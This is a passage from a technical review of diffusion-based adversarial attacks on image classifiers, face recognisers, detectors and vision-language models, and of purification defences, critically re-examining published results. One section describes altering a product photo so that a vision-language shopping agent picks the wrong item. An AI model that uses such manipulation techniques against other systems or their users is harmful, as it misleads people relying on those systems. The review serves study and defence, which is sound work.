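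| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9 | 36.4 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 0.136 |
| IDATA | 62.7 | 37.6 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 0.133 |

IDATA has the highest success rate with every surrogate model, but the choice of surrogate affects success far more than the choice among the best diffusion attacks. IDATA's rate ranges from 37.6 to 65.0 per cent depending on the surrogate, while the rates of ACA, DiffAttack, DiffAdvMAP and IDATA never differ by more than 6 points with the same surrogate. ACA alters the image much more than the other three, with almost no gain in success rate.

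The diffusion attacks' lead over pixel attacks also depends on the surrogate. The weakest diffusion attack beats the strongest of the other four attacks by 19 points with Mixer-B, but by only 2 with Inception-v3.

DiffAttack's lead over DI-FGSM comes mostly from classifiers built differently from the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI-FGSM fooled three older convolutional networks 72 per cent of the time, and DiffAttack fooled them 74 per cent of the time. On four transformers, the rates were 20 per cent for DI-FGSM and 53 per cent for DiffAttack.

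### Reading the comparison

These figures are error rates, although the original caption calls them "accuracy". In the row for clean (unaltered) images, for example, ResNet-50 has a figure of 7.3 and Inception-v3 has 19.5.

The eleven classifiers mislabel 10.6 per cent of the clean photographs on average (11.0 per cent without ResNet-50), and the attack rates include these mistakes. If every photograph misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified afterwards, IDATA turned about 58 per cent of the correct answers into errors, rather than 62.7 per cent. The same correction lowers DI-FGSM's rate from 40.5 to 33 per cent, so the gap between the two attacks barely changes.

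The averages in the Inception-v3 column above are 5 to 7 points lower than the printed ones, which run from 26.8 to 43.0 per cent. The printed averages include the surrogate itself, although they are labelled as excluding it. The column above leaves it out, as the other three columns do.

The IDATA team ran the comparison, and its error rates for pixel attacks are lower than those from an earlier test. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Jianqi Chen and colleagues found that PI-FGSM left other classifiers 58.4 per cent accurate, an error rate of 41.6 per cent. *IDATA* reports an error rate of 32.6 per cent, even though both papers give the same FID of 92.5. For DiffAttack, both papers report an error rate of 34.6 per cent. PI-FGSM therefore outperforms DiffAttack in Chen's paper but not in *IDATA*, and neither paper explains why.

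The team also chose IDATA's inversion depth to keep LPIPS within 0.14, while the other attacks used their official or default settings. The comparison with ACA is especially uneven because nobody tuned ACA to the same limit. IDATA's 2-point lead over DiffAttack, measured on 1,000 photographs with no reported margin of error, is too small to establish that IDATA is the stronger attack.

IDATA prompts the diffusion model with the name of the true class. This is a modest assumption, since an attacker can usually see what a photograph shows, and an untargeted attack already needs the correct label to push the classifier away from it. But the prompt helps keep the right object in the picture, so the results may not carry over to photographs that are hard to describe in a word.

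A stronger assumption is that the surrogate has learned similar things to the victim. All eleven classifiers sort pictures into the same ImageNet classes. A company's private classifier may use different labels and training photographs, and this comparison doesn't show how well the attacks would transfer to it.

Results on narrower subjects vary even more. The tests used photographs of birds and cars, and three convolutional classifiers that mislabelled 22 per cent of the birds and 25 per cent of the cars before any attack. On birds, DiffAttack's average error rate was 82.0 per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but only 47.5 per cent with SENet-154. With SENet-154, the colour attack cAdv reached 68.9 per cent, close to IDATA's 69.9. As with NCF, however, some of the labels counted as errors for cAdv may be correct for the recoloured birds.

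Researchers differ in how much access they give the attacker. Of the eighteen image attacks in their catalogue, Alotaibi and Ahmed class nine as white-box, eight as using a surrogate or an encoder, one as both white-box and black-box, and none as purely black-box. These labels are loose, since the catalogue lists DiffAttack as white-box although its main results are for classifiers the attacker has never seen.

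### Do people still see the same object?

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for how people see the result of an unrestricted attack. They must give the altered picture the same label as the original and must not find it noticeably more "modified" than ordinary photographs. The study tested the second condition.

The raters were 346 people recruited online, after checks for colour vision and understanding of the task. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They saw the pictures one at a time, without the original beside the altered version, and spent about seven seconds on each.

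The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel attacks. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, and AdvPP, DiffAttack and ACA are diffusion attacks.

| Attack | Success on the hardened classifier (%) | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
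| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

An attack passed only if the ratings showed that the average gap was no more than 0.2. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small. All six attacks failed by a wide margin. DiffAttack often left unnaturally smooth textures or damaged writing in the picture. ACA tended to produce an image that only vaguely resembled the original.

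These conditions made the changes easier to notice than they might be in everyday use. An attack has to change a picture more to fool a hardened classifier, and the raters knew that some pictures had been altered. The result still contradicts a general claim that people can't tell these pictures from real ones.

Automatic measures gave a different ranking. In *IDATA*, ACA's LPIPS is almost three times DiffAttack's, yet raters were somewhat more likely to mistake ACA's pictures for real photographs. The two tests used different pictures. They can also disagree because LPIPS compares a picture with its original, which the raters never saw, so a picture can differ greatly from its original and still look like a photograph to them.

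Fazlija and colleagues also tested fifteen measures, including LPIPS, that compare each altered picture with its original. The highest correlation with people's ratings was only 0.27 for DiffAttack and 0.14 for ACA. Each DiffAttack picture received an average of about two ratings, so some of the disagreement must come from noise in the ratings.

Measures that compare whole sets of pictures did worse still. On one closely related to FID, NCF, the attack people noticed most, scored best, and AdvPP, the one they noticed least, scored worst. Set size may explain part of this reversal, because such measures tend to give small sets a worse score, and AdvPP produced only 241 successful pictures, while NCF produced about 2,700.

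GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was a useful but uneven detector. It gave negative ratings to 89 per cent of DiffAttack's pictures, 61 per cent of ACA's and 29 per cent of AdvPP's, and positive ratings to 96 per cent of the real photographs.

None of this shows whether people still see the same *object*. A rater may be certain that someone has edited a picture of a lizard and still call it a lizard, while a convincing photograph may show a different species from the original. LPIPS and FID can't separate these cases, because neither identifies what the picture shows.

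Whether the altered pictures still show the labelled object matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 99 per cent on the original pictures, 53 per cent on those altered by DiffAttack and 27 per cent on those altered by ACA. Accuracy may be lower on ACA's pictures because ACA is the better attack, or because more of its pictures no longer show the labelled object.

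*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the kind of test that would help. Three people labelled each of 4,800 adversarial pictures, and the majority label was correct for 99.2 per cent of them. But a GAN made those pictures, and there were only twelve classes, ten of them types of scene. Recognising a bedroom is much easier than naming one of ImageNet's many dog breeds, so we can't assume that people would label inverted photographs as accurately.

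### Face recognition

A face recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. An attacker can try to make a photograph match someone else (impersonation) or stop it matching the person it shows (dodging). Much of this research presents the attack as a privacy tool that people would use to alter their own photographs before posting them, so that strangers could not look them up.

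*DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and Chellappa, 2023) uses a diffusion autoencoder, which describes a face in two parts. An encoder produces a semantic code for features such as expression and face shape, and DDIM inversion produces noise that holds the remaining detail. The attack changes the semantic code and keeps the recovered noise fixed to preserve the rest of the photograph. DiffAttack and ACA instead alter the noisy latent itself.

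The goal was to make 1,000 celebrity portraits match a chosen target person. The attack had no access to the victim recogniser and used other recognisers as surrogates. The table gives the percentage of portraits that the victim accepted as the target. TIP-IM is a pixel attack, and AMT-GAN changes make-up. The last column gives results with an added penalty for changing the shape and position of facial features.

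| Recogniser | No attack | TIP-IM | AMT-GAN | DiffProtect | DiffProtect with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.3 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 78.4 | 67.7 |
| IR152 | 3.8 | 35.3 | 41.9 | 60.3 | 48.7 |
| MobileFace | 1.1 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 77.9 | 69.3 |

DiffProtect did best on all three recognisers, and also on a second collection of faces, with success rates of 53 to 58 per cent. The recognisers used a fairly lenient threshold, set to accept 1 per cent of false matches, so a stricter system should be harder to fool.

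Some of the success probably comes from making the person look more like the target. Without the penalty, a face could take on the target's face shape, and adding the penalty lowered the success rate by about 9 to 12 points. Liu and colleagues asked online workers to rate from 1 to 10 how likely two photographs were to show the same person. The average rating fell from 8.9 for the smallest changes to 7.0 at the setting used in the table and 4.7 for the largest. They did not report ratings for two ordinary photographs of one person, so it is hard to judge how recognizable a person is at a rating of 7.0.

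The test also measures the wrong thing for privacy. It counts how often a portrait matches the target, but a portrait could match the target and still match its owner. A person hiding from a face search engine needs the portrait to stop matching them.

The team also replaced the diffusion autoencoder with a GAN, and the attack succeeded much less often. For example, a shorter version of the attack on IRSE50 succeeded 33.0 per cent of the time with the GAN and 60.7 per cent with the diffusion autoencoder. This supports the choice of a diffusion model, although the GAN and diffusion attacks limited changes to different kinds of code, so their limits aren't comparable.

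A commercial face-comparison service gave DiffProtect's portraits a higher average confidence of matching the target than it gave portraits from rival methods. That average doesn't show how many of the portraits the service would have accepted as matches.

Other face attacks use the diffusion model differently, so inversion is one option among several for faces, as it is for classifiers. Adv-Diffusion (2024) redraws parts of a face in the latent while trying to preserve the person's visible identity. Alotaibi and Ahmed report strong transfer between five recognisers when the attack uses a surrogate in place of the victim model. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) adds a gradient at each denoising step to push the face towards another identity. *DiffAttack* (2026), a face attack unrelated to the earlier DiffAttack, doesn't recover the photograph's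 noise; it mixes a fixed amount of random noise into the latent and denoises it. *Flux-Guard* (2026) searches the semantic code and the diffusion latent together.

### Object detectors and printed patches

An object detector finds and labels the objects in a scene, such as the people in a street. Attacks on detectors often use a patch, a small picture that someone could print and wear or stick on an object. Unlike the changes to an altered photograph, a patch is plainly visible, so it only has to look like an ordinary picture.

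*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) uses a diffusion model to make patches that fool several detectors. These patches were more effective than earlier ones on every detector tested. In a user study, people rated them natural 69 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the best earlier method and almost 100 per cent for real images. The participants first saw examples of what the researchers meant by "naturalistic", which may have influenced their votes. They also judged the patches alone, and the patches may look less natural on a person's chest.

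One patch attack relies on null-text inversion to recover the noise behind a picture the user has chosen. It then alters only a masked part of the latent, so that the result keeps the user's preferred style for a T-shirt. Alotaibi and Ahmed class both this attack and *Diffusion to Confusion* as white-box, meaning that the attacker can inspect the detector. Attacks that use a surrogate assume much less access.

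A printed patch must also work when distance, angle and light change. *Diffusion to Confusion* averages the attack over many simulated changes to achieve this. But simulation can't replace a test with a camera, and the survey's entries for these patches give no success rate for printed ones. The evidence for physical attacks is therefore much weaker than the evidence for attacks on digital photographs.

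Attacks can also change the whole scene instead of adding a patch. One such attack from 2025 lowered detection scores by only about 1.5 per cent more than its rivals, according to the same survey.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to decide what counts as an error. An attack can change a caption without making it wrong. Even when the caption is wrong, it can still give the attacker the information they wanted.

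AdvDiffVLM (2024) steers the denoising process to make a model misdescribe the picture. It uses several versions of the picture-and-caption network CLIP as surrogates, and its tests included both commercial assistants and openly available models. Alotaibi and Ahmed count it as one of only two attacks in their vision-language group that steer the diffusion process. Many of the others use a diffusion model only to draw a picture for a larger attack, without inversion. Alotaibi and Ahmed also conclude that low success on closed commercial models still limits the whole group.

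Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*, turned the attack into a form of protection. Someone can collect a person's photographs and ask a model to guess their age, income or job from the surroundings. Their method, CloakDiff, alters a photograph before its owner posts it, in two stages:

1. A diffusion model redraws the photograph. Guidance pushes its CLIP description towards that of an unrelated picture and disturbs the links between words and places in the image. A separate term preserves the layout, and an adjusted empty prompt, as in null-text inversion, improves the reconstruction.
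2. An invertible network hides the original photograph inside the altered one, so that the same network run backwards can recover it.

The protector needs full access to the diffusion model and to CLIP, but not to the model the snooper will use or the questions they will ask. The protector's and snooper's models are not always fully separate, though, because some vision-language models, such as LLaVA, contain a relative of CLIP.

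Lu and colleagues compared the captions each model gave before and after protection. The table shows SPICE scores, which measure how closely two captions agree about objects, their properties and their relations. The maximum score is 100, and lower scores mean stronger protection.

| Method | BLIP | UniDiffuser | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-RAE | 73.2 | 51.3 | 65.8 | 73.1 | 0.144 |
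| AttackVLM | 60.4 | 34.2 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 0.135 |
| AnyAttack | 53.5 | 33.1 | 52.9 | 53.4 | 0.302 |
| AdvDiffVLM | 48.4 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 48.9 | 0.209 |
| CloakDiff | 45.2 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 43.0 | 0.109 |

Of the five methods compared, CloakDiff changed the captions most and the picture least. The comparison on Qwen2.5-VL needs checking, though, because each of the four rival methods has almost exactly the same scores there as on BLIP, a much older and very different model. The paper supports the word "imperceptible" in its title with LPIPS and FID scores, which predicted human ratings poorly in the study by Fazlija and colleagues.

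In a more direct test, three models had to infer sex, income, education, occupation and marital status. Protection lowered the average score from 0.24 to 0.14 for MiniGPT-4, from 0.39 to 0.24 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.32 to 0.17 for LLaVA. The average reduction calculated from the individual figures is about 41 per cent, slightly less than the 45 per cent that Lu and colleagues state.

Even on unprotected photographs, the models scored only 0.28 to 0.42 for sex, which is worse than guessing between two answers. Refusals may have counted as mistakes. If so, some of the reduction could be due to more refusals rather than the removal of clues from the photographs. The protection also varied by attribute. LLaVA's score for occupation fell from 0.31 to 0.07, but its score for education fell only from 0.43 to 0.38.

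The nine models in the main tests included a small version of Qwen2.5-VL and none of the models behind the leading commercial assistants. The results therefore don't show whether CloakDiff would protect someone from the strongest current models.

Recovery of the original is good but not exact, with a typical error of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 without compression and about 8 after JPEG compression. Recovery needs only the protected picture and the hiding network, with no separate key, so anyone who obtains the network could undo the protection on every photograph made with it.

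## Can a defence that adds and removes noise stop them?

Partial diffusion can also clean a picture before it reaches a classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) proposed the best-known defence of this kind, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. (They are a different group from the Nie and colleagues who compared random and deterministic denoising.) Like SDEdit, DiffPure mixes a picture with random noise up to a fixed depth, then denoises it, adding fresh random noise at each step. The classifier receives only the denoised picture.

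The classifier needs no retraining, and its owner doesn't have to know which attack to expect. Nie and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. They took those pictures 10 per cent of the way through the noising process, and ImageNet pictures 15 per cent of the way. This leaves a signal share of about 0.90 for CIFAR-10 and 0.79 for ImageNet.

### Why the noise should remove an attack

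Researchers usually allow a pixel attack on CIFAR-10 to change each value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. At a signal share of 0.90, the noise has a typical strength of about 43 levels relative to the faded picture, which is much larger than the attack's change to any single pixel. The object remains recognisable because its broad shapes still stand out from the noise.

But the noise doesn't hide the attack as a whole. Suppose an attack shifts all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, some up and some down. Anyone who knows the pattern can add up all the values, counting the ones it lowered as negative. The attack contributes 24,576 levels to this total, while the random noise mostly cancels and contributes about 2,400. DiffPure therefore also needs the denoiser to remove the pattern. The denoiser was trained on ordinary pictures, so it tends to replace fine detail with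 the kind found in them.

The frequency example shows that adding random noise and then denoising should remove nearly all of a fine pixel pattern but leave most of a broad change. With a perfect model and a signal share of 0.79, the process leaves on average 99 per cent of a change at f = 2, 79 per cent at f = 10, 29 per cent at f = 30 and 4 per cent at f = 100.

Changes made through a diffusion model should survive better because the attacker's own denoiser has already suppressed most of the fine patterns. The attacker also judges each change by the classifier's output on the denoised picture, so the search favours changes that a denoiser leaves in place.

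Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of attacked pictures closer to that of clean ones. But the theorem doesn't give the distance that remains after a particular amount of noise, so they had to choose the amount by experiment. Accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily as they added more noise. Accuracy on attacked pictures first rose, as the noise removed more of the attack, and then fell, as it removed the subject too.

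### Inverted images against DiffPure

*IDATA* directly compares how well different attacks work against DiffPure. The researchers made adversarial pictures with Mixer-B as the surrogate, then put DiffPure in front of Mixer-B and measured how much of each attack's success disappeared. They also tested the pictures on four classifiers hardened by adversarial training.

| Attack | Success without defence (%) | Points lost under DiffPure | Success left (%) | Success on hardened classifiers (%) |
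|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 100 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 29.5 |
| PI-FGSM | 100 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 97.8 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 26.3 |
| cAdv | 100 | 39.2 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| VENOM | 82.2 | 13.4 | 68.8 | 57.8 |
| ACA | 92.5 | 15.8 | 76.7 | 61.0 |
| DiffAttack | 83.1 | 13.9 | 69.2 | 47.5 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 98.9 | 12.4 | 86.5 | 42.1 |
| IDATA | 96.4 | 6.8 | 89.6 | 62.8 |

The five diffusion attacks lost 7 to 16 points, and the other four lost 39 to 52. The pattern was broadly the same with three other purifiers.

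Having already passed through a denoiser seems to help a change survive, beyond the effect of being broad. ReColorAdv and cAdv change colours over broad areas, so by the frequency argument their changes should have survived. Nie and colleagues also warned that DiffPure can't handle colour-related corruptions. Yet both attacks lost about as much as the pixel attacks. The size of the visible change doesn't explain DiffAttack's smaller loss either, because DI-FGSM's pictures were about as close to the originals but DI-FGSM lost almost four times as much.

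The success rates measured after DiffPure overstate how much of the attacks' effect survives. Mixer-B mislabels 17.5 per cent of unaltered photographs, and purification causes further mistakes by redrawing detail. The comparison includes no error rate for purified clean photographs, so DI-FGSM's remaining 47.6 per cent success rate may include errors that DiffPure introduced.

### Adversarial training

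Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the picture. It repeatedly attacks the current version of the classifier and adds the resulting pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. The classifier learns to label such pictures correctly, but training takes much longer.

The protection is often specific to the attack used in training. Nie and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained against pixel-limited attacks on CIFAR-10 kept 49.0 per cent accuracy against those attacks but only 4.8 per cent against StAdv, which shifts parts of a picture slightly sideways. A network trained against StAdv had 53.9 per cent accuracy against StAdv and 0.1 per cent against the pixel attacks.

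The results in *IDATA* fit this pattern. One of the hardened classifiers is a version of Inception-v3, so we can compare it with the ordinary one. Hardening reduced PI-FGSM's success rate from 37.8 to 20.8 per cent and DiffAttack's from 55.6 to 48.5, but IDATA's rose slightly, from 60.6 to 64.4. All four hardened networks are early examples of adversarial training, so stronger modern versions could block more attacks.

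### When the attacker knows about the purifier

*IDATA* did not adapt its attacks to DiffPure. An adaptive attack includes the purifier in its search for a picture that the classifier gets wrong after purification. Most adaptive tests of purifiers use attacks that limit how much the pixels can change, so they measure the defence's general strength, not its effect on inverted photographs.

The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the picture in many small steps along the gradient, and resets any value that goes past the permitted limit to that limit. Because DiffPure is random, researchers add expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several purifications of the same picture. Another common test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks.

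In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6 per cent accuracy for their defence under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, more than five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, lowered that figure to 46.8 per cent. In the same year, Kang, Song and Li published another attack, *DiffAttack*, which targets purifiers and is unrelated to the inversion attack of that name. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient through every denoising step and lowered accuracy to 42.8 per cent.

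All the tests below use DiffPure with the same type of classifier and the same limit of 8 brightness levels:

| Test | How the attacker computed the gradient | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Treating the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.4 |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Solving a second differential equation | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Using fewer, longer denoising steps | 46.8 |
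| Kang and colleagues' *DiffAttack*, 2023 | Working through the steps in segments | 46.9 |
| The same attack, rechecked by Du and colleagues | Working through the steps in segments | 61.6 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact gradient through every step | 42.8 |

On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, Nie and colleagues reported 40.9 per cent for ResNet-50 and 44.4 per cent for a wider network. Du and colleagues found 22 and 34 per cent, but they used only 100 photographs, so each of their figures could be off by eight or nine points by chance.

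DiffPure still offers some protection, since a strong pixel attack usually reduces an unprotected classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. But adversarial training does better against the kinds of attack used in training. In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, three adversarially trained networks had 65 to 66 per cent accuracy under PGD.

Combining purification with adversarial training did not help either. Using a stronger attack, Lee and Kim found that purification made an adversarially trained classifier less robust, the reverse of what Nie and colleagues had reported. One such classifier kept 69.0 per cent accuracy without purification, 58.2 per cent with purification at a depth of 100 steps out of 1,000, and 53.0 per cent at 200 steps.

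### Why the early tests were too favourable

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker has followed the wrong gradient. The second is likely with purifiers, because computing an exact gradient through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory, as it does in attacks that search through a diffusion model. Researchers therefore used approximations.

The crudest approximation runs the purifier normally but ignores it when computing the gradient. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure this way and measured 86.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.8 per cent for the exact gradient under otherwise similar conditions. Nie and colleagues used a better approximation, the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation instead of storing the steps. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

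Lee and Kim give the example of SODEF, a defence that uses differential equations but no diffusion model. When the attack used the adjoint method, the classifier's accuracy was 57.8 per cent with SODEF and 53.7 per cent without it, so the defence appeared to help. When the attack used the full gradient, accuracy with SODEF fell to 49.3 per cent, which means the classifier was easier to fool with the defence than without it.

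Lee and Kim's approximation for DiffPure denoises the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the whole gradient fits in memory. Du and colleagues instead use checkpointing, which gives the exact gradient but roughly doubles the computing time. They also store the random noise from each step, so rerunning the step gives the same result.

Purification is also random, so a change to the image that works on one run may fail on the next, and the gradient from a single run is unreliable. PGD that averages gradients over several runs is more effective here than AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.8 per cent under PGD.

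The score is also uncertain. Du and colleagues repeated one test three times on the same 60 pictures, purifying each attacked picture once before classifying it. Accuracy was 48, 57 and 58 per cent. When they combined the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, it was 55, 57 and 58 per cent.

Randomness can also make a defence look *worse* than it is. Suppose the classifier gives the right answer after 95 per cent of purifications. An attacker who tries 100 times and counts the first mistake as a success will succeed 99.4 per cent of the time, even if the picture contains no effective attack. Du and colleagues warn against this way of counting. When they rechecked Kang and colleagues' *DiffAttack* with 50 purifications per picture, accuracy rose from the published 46.9 per cent to 61.6 per cent.

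Random denoising also has a smaller advantage under better attacks. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 70.6 per cent accuracy with random denoising and 39.9 per cent with deterministic denoising. Lee and Kim used a better attack at the same depth and measured 44.8 and 37.2 per cent. Much of the original advantage probably came from an attack that couldn't handle randomness.

### More noise, or the right amount for each picture

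Several later purifiers try to remove more of the attack without losing the subject. One early idea was to pull the denoised picture back towards the input. This looked harmless in a test that ignored the purifier's gradient, but under Lee and Kim's stronger attack it lowered accuracy from 38.4 to 24.1 per cent, and to 6.9 per cent with another measure of closeness. Pulling the picture towards an attacked input can bring the attack back.

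Lee and Kim's own defence purifies each picture eight times, lightly at first and more heavily at the end. It kept 55.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DiffPure, and 42.2 per cent on ImageNet. But Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for the new defence. Defences that haven't been tested against attacks designed for them have often turned out weaker than their inventors believed.

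Räber and colleagues also found evidence that some of the protection is real. They studied defences that compress and rebuild a picture, including one that could produce either plain or realistic pictures. Under their strongest attacks on ResNet-50, with a limit of 4 levels, accuracy was 16.3 per cent with plain pictures and 34.5 per cent with realistic ones. Further tests suggested that faulty gradients didn't cause the gap. Diffusion purifiers also produce realistic pictures, so they may benefit in the same way, but the researchers left them out because they considered that testing them required too much computation.

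Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, return to the idea of pulling the picture towards the input, but with far more noise and a deliberate offset. In most of their tests of individual settings, the noise reduces the signal share to about 0.004, so almost nothing of the picture is left. Each denoising step then computes

new image = (1 − w) · (result of ordinary denoising step) + w · target

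The target is the input plus a random shift whose size lies between two limits. The shift must be large enough to avoid restoring the attack and small enough to keep the image's subject. The weight w shrinks as the noise falls, and the pull stops at a signal share of about 0.75. When the pull continued to the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero.

NADD kept 59.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. It takes 1.08 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, compared with 4.1 seconds for DiffPure and 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight rounds.

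The ImageNet results don't establish that NADD is more robust than Lee and Kim's defence. Nguyen and colleagues describe NADD's 44.2 per cent accuracy as a record, two points higher than Lee and Kim's, but they report it under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim's figure comes from PGD, which usually lowers a purifier's accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, NADD kept 71.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 12 points more than under PGD. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed for NADD to future work.

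In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) vary the amount of noise from picture to picture. They estimate how far an input is from ordinary pictures by the size of its score, averaged over several noise levels, and add more noise to inputs that seem further away. They included this step in their adaptive attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean pictures from 89.7 to 93.3 per cent, but its accuracy under attack only from 48.0 to 48.6. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent and accuracy under attack from 30.3 to 33.7.

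Sun and colleagues also tried Diff-PGD, which redraws its altered pictures with a diffusion model. DiffPure kept 55.0 per cent accuracy against it on CIFAR-10, more than against ordinary PGD. This is weak evidence that purifiers resist diffusion attacks, because Diff-PGD ran for only five rounds, compared with 200 for PGD, and had to stay within the same pixel limit.

### Purifying web pages for an agent

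A classifier usually identifies one main object, but an AI agent may have to read small text or compare several products on a page. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers that process images before they reach an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. In one task, the agent chose a requested product from five on a simulated shop page. In the other, it answered questions about text in photographs.

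Their main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise to the areas that attract most of the vision model's attention and less elsewhere. The drop in performance on clean inputs depended heavily on how they prepared the picture. When they shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels, the size the diffusion model expects, the agent's accuracy on text questions fell by 35.7 percentage points. When they kept the full resolution and purified the picture in overlapping tiles, accuracy fell by 4.0 points if the agent took the most common answer from 20 purifications, and by 10.8 points if it averaged the scores of four purifications instead. On shop pages, the drop with the full-resolution version was 3.0 points.

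The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent would choose it. Lin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64 brightness levels, large enough to see, and designed some to survive compression and rescaling. Against those changes, the agent with the purifier chose correctly 85.0 per cent of the time. Simpler defences that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, such as JPEG compression, achieved at most 40.0 per cent.

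Adjusting the noise to the input didn't help here. The method of Sun and colleagues kept 56.7 per cent accuracy across the full set of attacks, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0. When Lin and colleagues added a smooth, broad change to a photograph, the estimated noise level rose by only about 1 per cent, because the change resembled ordinary picture content. Attacks that use inversion also tend to make broad changes, so they might barely raise the estimate too, though this study didn't include them. Removing the attention map from Divide-and-Conquer made no clear difference.

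All these attackers knew the agent's model but not its defence. When Lin and colleagues optimised the attack through the purifier, accuracy on 60 shop pages fell from 87.5 to 57.5 per cent. With JPEG compression, it fell from 40.0 to 8.3 per cent. Adding more noise outside the high-attention areas kept accuracy at 80.8 per cent, but increased the accuracy lost on clean pages to 5.3 points. A better attack could lower the 57.5, 8.3 and 80.8 per cent figures.

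## Can a photograph be protected by making its inversion fail?

People can also use adversarial examples to protect photographs they post. Before posting, they add a faint pattern meant to make a diffusion model fail, so that anyone who tries to edit the picture gets an unconvincing result. The diffusion model is now the target, and the would-be editor has a reason to purify the photograph.

### Disturbing the encoder or the noise predictor

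Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced a protection called PhotoGuard, which has two versions. The encoder version makes the photograph's latent resemble that of another picture, such as a plain grey one. It searches for the change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − z_grey‖²

where E is the encoder, x is the photograph and z_grey is the latent of the grey picture. No pixel value may change by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. The model then starts from a latent that describes the photograph badly, but it can still follow the prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked for a wedding picture of two men watching tennis, the model still drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

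The diffusion version instead searches for a change to the photograph that makes the edited image come out grey, whatever the prompt. It computes the gradient through only a few denoising steps, because the full gradient needed more than the graphics processor's 40 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers tested both versions on 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used FID to compare edits of protected and unprotected photographs. FID, which is higher when the protection disrupts the edits more, was 168 for the diffusion version, 131 for the encoder version and 83 for random noise of the same strength. The test somewhat favours the protection, because the researchers chose a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected photograph and reused it for the protected one. A real editor could try many seeds on the protected photograph.

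AdvDM targets the noise predictor. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, designed it to stop people from imitating an artist's paintings. It reverses the aim of training and looks for a change that makes the noise predictor's average error as large as possible:

maximise the average of ‖ε − ε(x_t, t)‖²

where x_t is the protected picture mixed with random noise ε, and the average covers many noise levels and random draws.

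Inversion adds no random noise and feeds the result of each step into the next, whereas AdvDM treats each noise level separately. PhotoGuard's encoder version does not use these steps. *DIA* argues that both methods are weak against editing by inversion because they do not match how inversion works.

### Disturbing the whole inversion path

DIA (DDIM Inversion Attack) runs the complete inversion while it searches for the protective change. It has two versions with different objectives. Let z be the latent of the protected photograph and I(z) the noise that inversion recovers from it. DIA-PT, named after the "process trajectory", maximises

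‖I(z) − z‖²

This pushes the end of the inversion path away from its start, so that the recovered noise becomes a poor basis for an edit. DIA-R also runs the model forwards again and maximises the reconstruction error:

‖R(I(z)) − (x + δ)‖²

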